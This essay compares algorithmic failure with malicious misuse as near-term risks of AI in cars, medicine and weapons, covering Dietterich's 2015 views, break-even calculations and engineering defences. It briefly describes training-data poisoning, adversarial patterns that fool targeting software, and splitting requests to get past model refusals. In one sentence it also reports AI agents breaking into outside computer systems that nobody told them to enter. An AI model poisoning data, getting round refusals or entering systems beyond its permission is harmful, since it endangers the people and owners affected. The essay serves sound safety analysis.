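# Algorithmic failure and malicious misuse as near-term risks of AI in high-stakes settings

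## Two kinds of risk and the 2015 argument about them

An AI system that drives a car, reads a medical scan or steers a rescue robot can hurt people by making a mistake when everyone involved wants it to work, or by working as designed for someone who wants to do harm. Engineers have limited time and money, so they have to decide how to divide them between preventing mistakes and stopping wrongdoers. The choice matters most in high-stakes settings, where a single error can kill, injure or cause large losses. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said in Communications of the ACM's video interview *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015) that it is one thing for the phone assistant Siri to get a film's starting time wrong, and something completely different for a self-driving car to have an accident or a surgical robot to kill the patient.

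### Dietterich's statement of March 2015

In March 2015, when Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), his university issued a news release about his views on the dangers of AI. The release, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), quoted him on self-driving cars, rescue robots and armed robots. He considered the stakes high in all this work and expected the machines to rely on "enormously complex algorithms". In his view, the main danger was that the algorithms "may not always work". His advice was to stay conscious of that risk and to "create systems that can still function safely even when the AI components commit errors".

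So he made a claim about which risk is biggest and gave a design rule based on the assumption that errors will happen. A designer who follows the rule still tries to improve the car's software, but also considers what the car will do in the seconds after an error.

Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were publicly warning about superintelligent machines in 2015, as Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015) recounts, and Dietterich was answering them. He told Stauth that he considered self-aware machines that want to exterminate humanity to be more science fiction than scientific fact. A computer can beat people at chess and still make a wrong move. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), Dietterich objected to the picture of AI as a kind of "Smartonium" that goes off like a nuclear chain reaction once enough of it is in one place.

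The contrast in the release is mainly between ordinary failure and runaway superintelligence, with crime grouped alongside failure. Stauth's opening sentence lists cyberattacks with mistakes and breakdowns among the most realistic risks. He later reports Dietterich's view that people who maliciously use AI to attack other computer systems are a real threat, and that this threat is a good place to focus some of the field's first work. This is Stauth's paraphrase, so its exact wording is weak evidence of Dietterich's views. Still, the phrase "may not always work" doesn't show that Dietterich dismissed misuse, given the rest of the release. He ranked failure first, but gave no argument there for ranking it above crime.

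He also welcomed Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research. The institute later recommended $200,000 for Dietterich's own project on detecting and explaining anomalies (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*). At that point, people worried about superintelligence and those worried about bugs could agree on much of the research.

### Five near-term risks

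Seven months after the release, Dietterich set out the view more fully with Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, an opinion article for computer scientists, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) doubted that an AI system could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever better successors, because computational complexity limits what algorithms for learning and reasoning can do. They accepted that self-design might still bring significant jumps in competence, and they wanted colleagues to keep studying loss of control even if the risk was very small and far off. They were more concerned about five near-term risks that grow as society hands high-stakes decisions to computers.

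The first risk on their list is bugs, which are clearly a kind of algorithmic failure. Some bugs in ordinary programs have led to deaths. Engineers who build software that learns from data have the added difficulty of ensuring that it behaves well in situations nobody foresaw.

Cyberattacks are the risk that involves deliberate harm. Dietterich and Horvitz describe an adversary who changes what a system does by manipulating the data it learns from or the preferences and trade-offs written into it.

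The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" is named after the tale of the apprentice whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. For example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles per hour because it takes the careless instruction literally. Nobody wanted that result, so this too is a failure, even if the code ran as written.

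Shared autonomy, or shared control, is harder to classify. Airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding what the aircraft was doing. A person who has not been paying close attention lacks a detailed picture of the situation and can make bad decisions. This is a kind of failure rather than misuse because no one intends harm, but the failure is in how the human and machine work together, and an investigator may find no single faulty component.

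The last of the five, the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth, is neither failure nor misuse. It could come about with every system working properly and every user meaning well. (The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a separate heading for harms of this sort, "systemic risks", next to malfunctions and malicious use, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains.)

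Three of the five risks are kinds of failure, one is deliberate harm and one is neither, though these counts don't measure how much damage each will do. In the deliberate case, the AI system is the target. The five don't include a criminal who uses a working AI system as a tool, although Stauth's release does. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) expected that AI systems would make up a growing share of what attackers can target and that attackers would probably use AI techniques themselves. Dietterich and Horvitz may have left out the criminal because the AI of 2015 was of little use to an ordinary one, but that is a guess.

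### One car, four kinds of harm

One example, a self-driving car, is enough to define the terms. Suppose the car can drive itself in some conditions, but in others only steers and brakes while a human driver supervises.

*Algorithmic failure* is harm from an AI system that errs or behaves in a way nobody intended, without anyone meaning to cause it. For example, a driverless car might fail to recognise that a lane is closed and drive in among the road workers. In a similar real case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three of the cars had entered one closure on U.S. Route 101, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the encounters on that road involved no injuries or collisions.

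*Malicious misuse* is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For example, someone could load a self-driving car with explosives and send it to an address. The software would drive the car there without making an error.

In an *attack on an AI system*, a person deliberately makes someone else's system malfunction. FedScoop's *Why AI's future is risky (but not scary)* (2015) reported that Dietterich described a "training-set poison" attack at a conference in September 2015. In this attack, an adversary contaminates the data from which the software learns so that the finished system behaves as the adversary wishes. A car that learned from such data might also drive into the closed lane. To the road workers, this would look exactly like an algorithmic failure, and people could tell the two apart only by investigating the cause.

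*Foreseeable misuse* is careless or mistaken use that the maker could have expected, such as a driver looking at a phone while the car is in its supervised mode. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. The investigators judged that Tesla's means of keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a system that permitted so much, and that drivers expected more of the system than it could do.

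The word "misuse" in that last term causes trouble because it can lead people to group an inattentive driver with a bomber. The EU's AI Act only partly helps. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. This definition doesn't exclude people who mean harm, since malice is often foreseeable too. Intent is a better way to separate the two risks. The driver with the phone then counts as a case of failure, and the person who poisons data as a case of deliberate harm, even though the poisoner works by making the car fail.

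### Accidents, and systems that fail while meeting their specification

Researchers who work on failure often call it "accident", and they usually cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In that paper, Amodei, Olah and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when a badly designed AI system is used in the world. More loosely, an accident happens when a system built for some task produces harmful results that its designer did not expect.

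"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. The designer may have given the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because that way is faster, or covers up a mess because it is rewarded for seeing none. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, and the robot extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. Or the objective may be right but the learning faulty, as when a robot that learned to clean offices is used on a factory floor. A car that encountered too few closed lanes in training would also fit this third category.

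Amodei and colleagues support work on security and privacy but treat both as separate problems. Their term "accident" is a little narrower than algorithmic failure as defined above, because it centres on design and training. A broken sensor or a muddled handover to a driver fits it less well.

Russell and colleagues offer a more formal way to see what goes wrong. When engineers prove a system correct, the theorem has the form

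$$\phi \Rightarrow \psi$$

where $\phi$ stands for assumptions about the environment and $\psi$ for requirements on the system's behaviour. A system with such a proof can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions may be false in the real world, say because the car's designers assumed that any road on the map is open. Or the requirements may be wrong. Russell and colleagues give the case of a robot vacuum cleaner whose instructions are to clean up as much dirt as possible: it dumps its load on the floor and cleans it up again, for ever. The requirement should have been a clean floor.

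The scheme also shows where deliberate harm fits, although Russell and colleagues do not use it for that. An attacker can be someone who makes $\phi$ false on purpose, so work on robustness against surprises may also give some protection against attacks. Dietterich later defined robust AI to include safety under cyberattack as well as under sensor failure and operator error, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Malicious misuse is different because it can occur when $\phi$ is true and the system satisfies $\psi$, as with the car carrying explosives, so a better proof would not prevent it. Security, which Russell and colleagues describe as preventing manipulation by unauthorized parties, would not prevent it either, because a paying customer is authorized to choose the destination.

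### What "near-term" meant

In 2015, "near-term" referred roughly to a period of time. FedScoop reported that Dietterich expected systems to have greater power to decide and act within five to ten years. The term also referred to the type of machine that companies and armed forces were already trying to build. Russell and colleagues discussed self-driving cars, automated trading and autonomous weapons under short-term research, and systems that learn with humanlike breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks under long-term research.

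Ten years later, self-driving cars carry passengers. According to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, across 15 markets, and teenagers aged 13 to 17 can ride without an adult in eight areas. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

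In an interview with Annie Athon Heck, after a self-driving Uber car had killed a pedestrian, Dietterich said it was still unclear whether full automation could make it safe for a driver to stop paying attention. At the 2015 conference he had gone further and said that nobody should ever create a fully autonomous system, meaning one that people cannot control. A driverless taxi does not quite fit that definition, since the company can withdraw it from a road and a regulator can order it off, as both did in California. But that kind of control takes days, so it cannot help a passenger in the two seconds before a collision.

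Now that these machines are in use, evidence can replace some of the predictions relied on in 2015, though no one kind of evidence can settle where effort should go first. Crash investigations can establish why a particular car did what it did and whether anyone meant harm, but not how often such events happen. Failure rates measure that by dividing failures by exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred, such as miles driven or hours worked. Experiments can test what an attacker is able to do to a system. They can also measure uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other tools, but not how many people will try. Records of deliberate misuse cover only what was detected. Incident counts allow failure and misuse to be compared, but they depend on who reports what. Expert surveys give informed opinion about harms that may not have happened yet. The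 hardest cases to classify involve AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by using software tools, which have broken into outside computer systems when no person intended it. The owner of the computers sees an attack, but it counts as an algorithmic failure under the definitions here because no person meant harm.

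## The case for working on failure first, and the case against

Dietterich ranked failure first in 2015 without arguing for the ranking. Other researchers have since given reasons that would support it, though most wanted more work on failure and did not compare it with criminal misuse. Each reason has a counterargument, and some counterarguments are strong enough to change what an engineer should do.

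### Errors at any hour, attacks at a chosen one

A driverless car can make a mistake in any mile it drives, whereas an attack happens only if somebody decides to carry one out. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) compare AI with space shuttles and nuclear power plants, which caused famous disasters even though there were never many of them. They expect AI to spread throughout society, which would give it far more chances to fail. Under enough different conditions, even very rare malfunctions will eventually occur.

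They also expect people to stop watching a system that usually works. In one of their invented scenarios, a tanker has a computer vision system that spots obstacles in fog better than any sailor, so captains sometimes don't post a lookout. One night the system misses some half-sunken debris, which tears open the hull.

The reply is that a person who means harm doesn't have to wait for an accidental failure. He can search for an input that makes the system fail, then use it when it will do the most damage. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, insurgents steal the code of an air force's targeting software and work out which painted patterns it mistakes for enemy vehicles. They paint those patterns on parked school buses, and their leader's convoy sets off the next morning just as the buses start their rounds. Analysts order strikes on the buses, and the convoy gets away. The software might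 have misread a bus by accident, but probably not just when the insurgents needed it to.

An attacker may also be able to strike many machines at once. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes robots that all run the same AI system or take orders from the same server. One attack could make them all fail together, on a scale that would otherwise be implausible. The report's worst case is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons.

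This part of the reply is weaker than it seems, because machines that share software also share its bugs. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a taxi company updates its driverless cars so that they brake when they recognise a human face near the windscreen. City buses happen to be carrying advertisements showing Bruce Springsteen's face, so the taxis stop short whenever they come near a bus, and thousands of collisions follow with no attacker involved. The failure did depend on a coincidence, though, and an attacker could have arranged the same thing.

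These stories are fiction, so they can show how a harm might come about but not how often it would.

### A break-even calculation

Everyday errors would do more harm on average than a mass attack if the attack were unlikely enough. The example below uses invented round numbers for a hypothetical fleet to show what determines how unlikely it would have to be.

Suppose that 4,000 driverless cars cover 200 million miles a year between them, and that their own errors cause 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. That makes 200 × 0.01 = 2 serious crashes a year. Now suppose that an attacker gets a malicious command to all 4,000 cars and 5% of them crash seriously, which makes 200 crashes. If $p$ is the probability of such an attack in any one year, attacks cause $200p$ crashes a year on average. Failure does more expected harm only if

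$$200p < 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 1\%.$$

So even an attack that comes about once a century would do as much harm as all the everyday errors put together.

If the cars were worse, with 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, they would have 42 a year, and the threshold would rise to 42/200, or 21%. Attacks would then be the larger expected problem only if we expected a mass attack more often than roughly every five years.

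The general formula for the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{rM}{fN}$$

where $r$ is the number of serious crashes per million miles, $M$ is the number of miles in millions, $N$ is the number of cars that an attack reaches and $f$ is the share of those that crash. Engineers who succeed in reducing failures lower $r$, and the threshold falls with it. The safer the machine, the stronger the case for working on attacks.

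Engineers can also change $N$. If the company splits the first fleet into ten separate groups, so that one attack can reach only 400 cars, the attack causes 20 crashes instead of 200 and the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. Buying more cars of the same kind does not change the threshold if an attack can reach all of them, because $M$ and $N$ grow together.

But nobody knows $p$. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI risk has neither the record of similar events that insurers use to estimate the probability of car accidents nor the exact model that lets a poker player calculate odds. They argue that the published probabilities are therefore personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They mostly have catastrophes in mind, but the contrast applies here as well,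 because a company can count its crashes but not attacks that haven't happened.

A company can learn only a limited amount about the risk of an attack from years without one, and it learns least about the safest cars. If the chance of an attack were 21% every year, a fleet would have only about a 9% chance of going ten years without one. Ten years without an attack would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true figure is below 21%. If the chance were 1%, the fleet would have about a 90% chance of the same record, so the company would learn very little from it. Past years are also an unreliable guide because a war or a new hacking tool can suddenly change an attacker's plans.

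Even if everyone agreed on $p$, the larger risk would not always be the better one to work on. Suppose the safer fleet has two serious crashes a year from errors and faces a 0.5% yearly chance of attack, which adds one crash a year on average. Suppose also that a year's engineering could prevent 0.2 crashes a year by removing a tenth of the errors, or 0.5 by halving the chance of attack. The company should then work on attacks, although failure is the larger risk. If reducing errors took less work, it could be better to start with them, so Dietterich's claim about the biggest risk isn't enough to decide what to do first.

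The calculation covers only attacks on the cars themselves. It doesn't apply to malicious misuse in general, because the harm a fraudster does with a chatbot doesn't depend on how many miles people drive.

### Systems that do not work as claimed

Another argument for starting with failure is that many AI products are broken. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work." They picked 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 from a public collection of more than 800 incidents and controversies contributed by journalists and others. In each case, the technology was claimed to use AI or data, and its failure led to the reported harm.

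Some of the systems in the survey were built for impossible tasks, such as telling from a face whether a person is a criminal. Others had engineering faults or failed in real conditions, and some sellers had exaggerated what their products could do. Michigan's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One man it flagged went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, the company that ran an English test for foreign students used voice recognition in 2015 to look for people who had sent someone else to sit the exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the method. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.

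Raji and colleagues conclude that people should first ask whether a product works, and weigh its benefits against its drawbacks only if it does. They say a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on the market. On misuse, they similarly argue that anyone who fears an AI system will work too well is assuming that it works at all.

The 283 cases show that AI can fail in many ways and that the results can ruin lives. They can't show how common failure is, because Raji and colleagues selected them for being failures and nobody counted the systems that worked. They also can't show that failure is more common than misuse, because a search of the same collection for deliberate harm would have produced a list of misuse cases instead.

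The argument that a system has to work before anyone can misuse it is also weaker than it sounds, because a criminal can use a much less reliable system than a hospital can. Brundage and colleagues note that crude phishing, in which a fraudster sends fake messages to get passwords or money, can be profitable despite a very low success rate because the fraudster sends so many. In mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Raji and colleagues complained that people were exaggerating what language models could do for propagandists, though they accepted that the threats were credible. The models have improved a great deal since, so this part of their case has weakened more than the rest.

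With weapons, fixing failures can increase the harm from misuse. The physicist Sidney Perkowitz wrote *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (Nautilus, 2018) a few weeks after two fatal crashes, one involving a self-driving Uber and the other a Tesla on Autopilot. He considered AI built to kill in war a much more pressing danger than either kind of car. One of his fears is that a ruler could have weapons that target a whole group of people by their skin colour. Fixing the errors in such a weapon would make it more dangerous to those people.

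But Perkowitz also worries about failure. He imagines a machine that aims and fires faster than any soldier but lacks the wider intelligence to tell whether the target is appropriate. Better engineering might protect bystanders from such a machine, but it would not protect someone the user has chosen to kill.

It is also unclear when a weapon that works counts as misuse. A government may call a strike lawful defence while the people under it disagree. Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they judge harm from the victim's point of view. That definition would cover much ordinary warfare.

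### Which risk gets less attention

People who want to do the most good with a limited budget often look for neglected problems, where they expect easy work to remain. Those who favor working on failure first and those who favor working on misuse first have each claimed that their problem is the more neglected.

In 2021, Arnold and Toner wrote that many people were worried about intentional misuse, and that accidental disasters were also an urgent concern. They added that the US government and private industry spent billions of dollars a year on AI research and development, almost none of it on safety research. This is good evidence that safety research was underfunded, but it doesn't show how spending on preventing accidents compared with spending on preventing misuse.

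Raji and colleagues come closer to comparing failure with misuse. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines which found that few mention that a product might not work as advertised. Where the guidelines deal with preventing wrongdoing, they focus mainly on bad actors with products that work.

Brundage and colleagues said the opposite in 2018. In their view, both work on AI and society and research on AI safety had so far focused more on unintentional harms, such as algorithmic bias in the case of the former. They knew of no comprehensive study of AI and malicious intent. The 2018 report and the 2021 brief may not conflict, since Helen Toner is an author of both. The report mostly covered what researchers studied, while the brief covered what people worried about three years later.

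International policy work was addressing failure by 2024 at the latest. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a section on "product functionality issues", which covers users who misunderstand what a general-purpose system can do and rely on it too heavily. It warns that some of these problems may appear only in real use, so tests before release would not catch them.

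None of these writers counted the researchers or the money devoted to each risk, so neglect is a poor reason for putting either first. It may still be a good reason inside a particular company, where a manager can find out how many people work on each.

### What the builder controls

The most practical reason to begin with failure is that the people who build a system can usually do something about it. Raji and colleagues trace many failures to developers' choices, such as how to define the problem, which data to use and how to test the result. In 2011, for example, Idaho built a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The team threw out two-thirds of its records because of errors and data that made no sense, then built the formula from the rest.

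In 2014, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could silence by waving a hand, after testing showed that the sensor might switch the alarm off when nobody meant to. Detecting a wave perfectly is impossible, so the alarm needed a second safeguard against accidental shutdown. Nest could add one without having to catch or outwit anybody. With deliberate misuse, a criminal might study the repair and look for a way around it.

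Builders have limited control even over failures. In one year, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which greatly increased the chance of identifying the wrong person. The software company could have added warnings or made the program reject bad pictures, but it wasn't present when officers chose the photographs.

The builder may have hardly any control over malicious misuse. Brundage and colleagues point out that a drone that delivers packages need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. They also expected AI techniques to spread quickly, because other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks and many papers came with source code.

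"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates the problem with a fictional attack in Berlin. An unknown person buys an office-cleaning robot for cash, hides a bomb in it and sends it into the underground car park of a ministry that uses the same model. The robot follows the ministry's own robots into the building and cleans alongside them until it detects the finance minister. Then it drives up to her and the bomb goes off. The manufacturer can help the police find the shop that sold the robot, but not the buyer. As with a car carrying explosives, the robot may have had no fault for an engineer to repair.

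Builders still bear some responsibility for misuse. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and to warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. But developers who follow this advice must guess what strangers will do, which is harder than finding out why an alarm switches itself off.

### Causes behind the last step

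In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves too much out, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The remedies then tend to be equally narrow. People try to change the wrongdoer's motives, keep the technology away from him, or get engineers to be more careful.

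Their main example is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that braking off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

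The death is still a case of algorithmic failure, since nobody meant to hurt the pedestrian. But a company that responded by buying better cameras would have left the pressure in place, and its engineers might have made another unsafe trade-off for the same reason.

Some harms, such as the effect of automation on jobs, which Dietterich and Horvitz list, are neither accidents nor misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the theory that Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about this theory. In a modern version, AI makes it easier to track an enemy's missiles and submarines. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate then feels pressure to escalate first, and the resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

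*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, builds on this objection. It sorts risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those people act as one and whether they act deliberately. One category covers harm that no single institution is mainly responsible for, and its example is the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash counts as a failure because no one intended it, but no company could have found the cause by inspecting its own software. The argument that builders control the causes of failure is therefore weak in cases like this.

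Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim to have an easy alternative. They want historians and social scientists to join the engineers, and governments to develop common rules, but they admit that the effects of new technology are very hard to predict. An engineer with a budget to spend this year can't do much with these proposals, though a regulator or chief executive can do more. The Uber case suggests that such people sometimes have more influence over failure than the person writing the code.

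### Who should defend against accidents, and who against misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than Zwetsloot and Dafoe about competition, at least between companies. They think the firms that develop and deploy AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, as with other technologies. They expect market forces to give these firms enough reason to prevent accidents in many cases, and they want safety regulation where market forces are not enough.

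Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from self-driving cars. In their account, Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulators, and it was too early to say how its attitude to safety would affect the company. They believe that safety helped cause these results, which is plausible but hard to establish from four companies, one of which still had an unknown outcome. Uber was also penalised only after its engineers had switched off the brake under competitive pressure and a pedestrian had died.

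Their own counterexample is social media, where companies have arguably paid too little attention to the safety of the algorithms that choose what people see, and the market has not corrected them. When a car crashes, investigators can often connect the crash to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Proving how a news feed affected someone is much harder. The market therefore does more to prevent failures in robotaxis than in systems whose mistakes are difficult to trace.

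Narayanan and Kapoor look to people other than the model's developer to prevent misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the email is for a marketing campaign or a phishing attack. If the developer trains the model to refuse anything that might be harmful, it will turn away honest users, and criminals can still break the job into innocent-looking pieces. They argue that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things.

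One view is that the main defences against misuse belong where the attack arrives. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block dangerous websites and employers can train their staff. For biological weapons, the main defence belongs at the point where someone tries to buy the materials. On this view, whether failure or misuse should come first depends on the organisation. A company that makes medical software should mostly work on the software's errors, while one that sells synthetic DNA should mostly work on screening its customers.

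The division of labour is harder to maintain when a criminal attacks an AI system. An email filter can't protect a fleet of driverless cars from a false software update. Only the people who build and run the fleet can secure it, so they have to deal with accidents and attacks out of the same budget, as in the break-even example. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer Perkowitz.

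Kapoor and Narayanan returned to misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI is changing the economy slowly. But he is much more pessimistic about its dangers, because AI models develop abilities that even their developers didn't foresee, and he thinks this could justify government restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of his point, because a hospital may take years to adopt a new AI tool, but an attacker doesn't have to go through any such process.

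They still oppose relying mainly on restrictions, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. They argue that if a ban delays misuse by a few months at most, the urgent job is to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before criminals get the same tools.

Much then depends on whether those defenders do the work in time. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on this kind of preparation underwhelming, and they don't expect the change to be smooth. A small hospital can't rebuild its computer security in the three months after someone publishes a new model. Until it does, the refusals that developers train into their models may be among the few obstacles to an attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan consider those refusals brittle but accept that refusals can slow down a casual wrongdoer.

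## How engineers guard against failure and against attack

Engineers have to assume that the AI part of a machine will sometimes be wrong. Dietterich returned to this problem in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the published version of his presidential address to the AAAI. It describes eight ideas that researchers were pursuing, which he called a start. Some deal with "known unknowns", the uncertain things a system can reason about, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. For example, a planner can accept a slightly slower journey on average to avoid the worst outcomes. Others deal with "unknown unknowns", things the system's models leave out altogether, such as a kind of vehicle that never appeared in the training data. For these, Dietterich suggested detecting anomalies and running a portfolio of different models, so that one model's omission doesn't determine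 the result.

Much of the research on guarding against failure and attack tries to make the AI itself more robust. More recent work relies more on the parts around it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) don't want the system to depend on everyone trusting the model. They argue that a model's strong benchmark score doesn't show that the car containing it behaves correctly, because information can get lost or change meaning between the sensors, the planner and the brakes.

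### Hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers start by listing the ways a machine could hurt someone. They judge how bad each would be, how often the situation arises and whether a person could still prevent the harm. For each serious hazard, they write a requirement for the whole machine, such as that a car must not enter a lane closed for roadworks. Then they work out which AI errors could cause the car to break this requirement. The software might miss the cones, recognise them too late to stop, or classify them as rubbish.

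Requirements like this concern objects, distances and times, whereas a neural network starts from pixels. Zheng and colleagues therefore want an explicit description of the scene in between, which other software can check. They also want the perception software to accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with its uncertainty and the conditions under which the label is reliable, and to report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. The car would then be testing, as it drives, whether $\phi$ in Russell and colleagues' formula $\phi \Rightarrow \psi$ is still true.

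Engineers can also count people who might misuse a system among its hazards. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote recommendations for the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They advise developers to look for unintended uses and misuses when they first map a system's risks. They also warn that several high-stakes uses could fail together if they all depend on the same general-purpose model.

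### Noticing an unfamiliar input

Once deployed, a system needs a way to detect inputs that differ from its training data. A common method measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. Another compares the model's "features", its internal representation of the input, with those of the training data.

Both can miss an input that is obviously strange to a person. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. A feature-based detector ranked a random dog image as stranger than a random image from the familiar classes 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

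Using a model's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images fails for a related reason. A model that is familiar with cats can still be unsure about a blurred one, and it can give a confident answer about an unfamiliar dog that looks to it like a cat. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and groups of models did not solve this problem. Keeping only the most useful features improved a feature-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average, but they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features. Features chosen for one kind of unfamiliar image also made the detector worse on others, so tuning a detector to past cases may make it less able to detect new ones.

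### Declining to decide

A system can also give each answer a confidence score and, when the score falls below a threshold its designers set, refuse to answer and pass the case to a person. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces this idea to C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on the trade-off between errors and refusals.

Suppose a system that reads medical scans makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs, an error rate of 1%. Suppose also that the 500 inputs it is least sure of contain 80 of those errors. If the system passes these 500 to a doctor, it decides the other 9,500 itself and gets 20 wrong:

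$$\frac{100-80}{10{,}000-500} = \frac{20}{9{,}500} \approx 0.21\%.$$

On the scans the system keeps, the error rate falls by almost four-fifths, and the doctor reads only one scan in twenty. All of this benefit comes from ranking the doubtful cases correctly, because 500 scans passed on at random would have contained about five errors and left the rate at 1%.

The 0.21% error rate leaves out the doctor's own mistakes. If she gets 5% of the 500 hard scans wrong, that adds 25 errors, for a total of 45 in 10,000, or 0.45%. The arrangement would do worse than the system alone only if she got more than 80 of the hard scans wrong, or 16%.

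A better ranking would do more. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. If $a$ is the system's accuracy when it answers everything and $c$ is the share of cases it keeps, the ideal accuracy on those cases is

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a.\end{cases}$$

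In the example, $a$ is 0.99 and $c$ is 0.95, so the ideal system would make no errors on the cases it kept. It would need to hand over only the 100 scans it would otherwise have got wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall of real systems to several causes. Some scans are ambiguous even to a perfect reader, the model may be too simple, the test set may be too small to set the threshold well, conditions may have changed since training, and the confidence scores may rank cases in the wrong order. Engineers often adjust a model's scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. This makes the scores more accurate but can leave their order unchanged. If every 99% becomes 95% and every 90% becomes 80%, for example, the doctor still receives the same scans.

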